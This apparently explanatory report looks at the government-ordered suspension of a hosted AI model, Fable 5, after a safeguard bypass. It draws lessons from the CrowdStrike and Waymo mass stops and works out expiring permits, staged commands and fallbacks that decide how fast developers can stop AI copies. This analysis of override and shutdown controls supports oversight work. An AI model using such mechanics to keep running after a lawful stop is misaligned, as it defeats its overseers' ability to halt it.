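Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had revealed no capability unique to Fable 5. When it repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company also warned, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

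Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the rules didn't require them to. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of danger Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking added that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

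Anthropic has the better evidence about what this bypass achieved, although the tests were its own and it wanted its product back on sale. The government's concern had some basis, because filters were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a small hole in them might have signalled larger ones. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government could probably have left Fable 5 running while Anthropic trained the new filter.

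### If Anthropic had been unable to switch the models off

Suppose Anthropic had delivered Fable 5 to customers' own machines without keeping any remote access, as it did with the Pentagon's version of Claude.

The government would have had a stronger legal case if customers had held their own copies of the model. Harvard Law Review considers access to a model's weights probably a release of technology, but doubts that sending prompts to a hosted model is one. The order would have achieved much less, though, because it could have stopped further deliveries but Anthropic could not have retrieved the copies already abroad. Customers would have kept using the model. Anyone who had found a bypass could also have continued, since Anthropic could not have forced the new filter on them.

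In this case, that would probably have been better for customers and not much more dangerous for anyone else. It would have been far worse if the bypass had let people attack power grids. Nobody could be certain on 12 June how dangerous the bypass was, and an override is most valuable when a danger is serious but not yet proven.

Without a switch, the argument would also have come before release. A government that knows it can't recall a model has more reason to demand a review first, and a cautious developer has more reason not to release it at all. Customers might then have waited months for Fable 5 instead of losing it for 18 days.

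The switch also exposed Anthropic to pressure, because the company could obey the order within hours and faced penalties if it didn't. A company that can't carry out an order has time to explain this and go to court. If the switch could have distinguished customers by nationality, Americans would have kept access, but every foreign customer would still have lost it, including those in allied countries.

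### CrowdStrike and the stalled robotaxis

Mass stops can also happen by mistake. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software read data that wasn't there, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

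CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company had sent the update to all these computers at once, after an automatic check missed the error. It later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

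A hosted AI model is easier to restore because the developer can start serving it again. The 18 days in June were spent on negotiations and a new filter, not on repairing customers' machines. An override for robots or for models on customers' own computers could cause the same trouble as CrowdStrike's update if a stopped system can no longer receive the command to resume.

San Francisco had a different kind of mass stop on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests had piled up faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and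 blocked traffic, and the company suspended the service.

Waymo's cars stopped in the street because they depended on a remote service staffed for a normal day, and the blackout made many of them need it at once. Nobody at Waymo had decided to stop them. In August 2023, about ten driverless taxis from Cruise, another operator, stalled in the same city, and Cruise blamed mobile networks overloaded by a music festival. Stopping in traffic was a poor safe state for both fleets. A car that can't get a response from the remote service should, where possible, pull over before it stops.

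### How long a disconnected copy should keep running

A copy of an AI system that runs on a customer's machine or in a robot needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach its developer. The developer could, for example, issue permits that expire, so that a copy nobody can reach doesn't run forever.

Suppose each permit lasts 24 hours and the copy requests a new one every six hours. If it gets a permit at 6 a.m. and the connection fails just before the noon renewal, the copy can still run for 18 hours. This is the worst case, since a failure just after 6 a.m. would leave almost 24 hours. An outage of up to 18 hours therefore stops no customers, provided that a copy that misses a renewal tries again every few minutes.

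Now suppose the developer discovers a dangerous defect and withdraws all permits. A connected copy stops when it receives the stop command or, at the latest, when it next asks for a renewal. A disconnected copy stops when its last permit runs out, at most 24 hours later. In general:

longest time a disconnected copy can run after withdrawal = length of the permit

longest outage that stops nobody = length of the permit − time between renewals

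| Permit lasts | Renewal every | A disconnected copy stops within | An outage stops nobody if it lasts up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |

Shorter permits stop a dangerous copy sooner, but they also let brief faults, including the developer's own, shut systems down. With one-hour permits, if the server that issues them breaks at night, the developer's staff have 45 minutes to repair it before the first customers' systems stop, and after an hour every customer's system has stopped. With 30-day permits, a broken server is hardly urgent, but a defective copy could run for another month.

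Renewing the permit more often has a smaller drawback than lengthening it. If a copy renews every hour instead of every six, it can survive an outage of 23 hours, and a disconnected copy still stops within 24. The developer has to handle six times as many renewals, and should spread them over the day. With six-hour renewals spread evenly, a 20-hour outage would stop about a third of the copies. If all copies renewed at the same moment, an outage that began just before a renewal would stop them all after 18 hours.

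Permits are too slow for some dangers. A payment agent that sends €900 to a fraudster every ten seconds would send €324,000 in an hour and about €7.8 million in 24 hours. The agent may have lost contact with its developer but not with the bank, perhaps because the fraudster blocked only the developer's connection. A local spending limit has to cap these losses, while the permit prevents the fraudster from running that copy of the agent indefinitely.

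When a permit expires, the copy doesn't have to shut down completely. The payment agent could stop sending money but keep reading invoices and drafting payments for a person to approve. A robot could put down what it is carrying and return to its charging station. Staff should get a warning well before the permit expires, for example when a copy has missed two renewals.

### What customers and developers can do

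Some risk of a mass stop comes with any useful override. Several measures reduce that risk or help customers cope, but some also make a justified stop less effective:

| Measure | What it costs | Does it weaken the override? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate controls for customers and regions | More systems to run, test and keep secure | Slightly, because stopping everyone takes longer and staff may miss a division |
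| Commands sent in stages | Delay | Yes, unless the developer can skip the stages in an emergency |
| Older model as a fallback | Poorer results and a second set of tests | Only if the older model has the same defect, or the user is the danger |
| Second supplier | Another contract, and instructions tuned for two models | Yes against harmful users, but usually not against a defect in one model |
| Manual working | Trained staff and regular practice | No |
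| Transfer of control if the developer fails | Fees, and another holder of sensitive keys | Yes, if the new holder can keep the system running but can't judge when to stop it |

Separate controls keep a problem in one region or at one customer from stopping service for the rest. They would have helped in June only if the government had accepted a way of dividing customers that Anthropic could carry out, such as the later list of organisations. Regional controls also work poorly against fraud, because a fraudster can open an account in another region.

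Sending out a restriction in **stages** helps most when the restriction itself is a mistake. Suppose a developer with 10,000 customers sends a restriction to 100 of them first, to another 1,000 ten minutes later, and to the remaining 8,900 ten minutes after that. If the restriction breaks customers' systems, as CrowdStrike's update did, staff can halt it after the first 100. But if the danger is real, most customers stay exposed for 20 minutes, which is long enough for a payment agent to send a fraudster €108,000. Developers should use stages for uncertain alarms and planned changes, and let two authorised people skip them when delay would cause serious harm. They should normally resume service in stages too, since waiting is usually safe at that point.

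**An older model** was the obvious fallback in June, because Opus 4.8 remained available. Copilot users had a smaller disruption on 30 July, when a fault made Fable 5 unreliable there for about an hour. GitHub advised them to choose another model or let Copilot choose one, according to Pingoru's *GitHub incident* (2026). A programmer can do that in seconds and will probably notice if the answers get worse, but an agent that works overnight needs a replacement already tested on the same tasks.

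Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their own policies, promises to customers and data rules before they switch models. They should also find every tool that still calls the suspended model, including tools that refer to it by another name. For a payment agent, the safest automatic fallback would let the older model draft payments but not send them until someone has compared its work with the usual results.

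**A second supplier** protects a customer against one developer's mistakes, commercial decisions or bankruptcy. It gives less protection against a government that has power over both suppliers. Sobhan reports that in the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. Two suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company, so one outage could stop both.

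Running a downloaded model on the customer's own machines avoids most of these problems, but it also weakens the override more than any other measure. Customers who keep such a model in reserve for honest reasons need their own way to monitor and stop it.

**Manual working** is the only measure in the table that doesn't weaken the override at all. It may even make a justified stop more likely, because the developer's staff will hesitate less if they know that customers can cope. But clerks may not be able to keep up with the work. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments every working day and a clerk can make 60. In a suspension as long as the one in June, about 12 working days, one clerk would leave 1,680 payments undone and three would leave 240. A company that can't spare three clerks should decide in advance which payments are urgent.

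Contracts can shift some of these costs to the supplier. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the brief outages that suppliers usually give credits for and the long ones that might let a customer end the contract. The firm recommends remedies that increase with the length of the suspension, starting with notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract. A small customer may not get such terms, and lower fees won't get its own suppliers paid on time.

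**Transfer of control** matters most when systems depend on permits. If the developer goes bankrupt and its permit server shuts down, every working copy with a 24-hour permit stops within a day. To prevent this, the developer could leave sealed copies of the signing keys with a trustee, who would take over when a court declared the company insolvent. To keep a hosted model running, a cloud company would also need the model itself and money.

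The trustee must take on the duty to stop dangerous copies along with the power to renew their permits. An accountant who renews every permit each morning would keep customers working but could not recognise a defect. If no competent successor can be found, the trustee could renew permits for a fixed period, say 90 days, so that customers can move to another system, and then let the permits lapse. The contract should also state that a safety stop or a lawful government order doesn't count as a failure of the developer. Otherwise customers could use the transfer to restart a model that the developer had good reason to stop.
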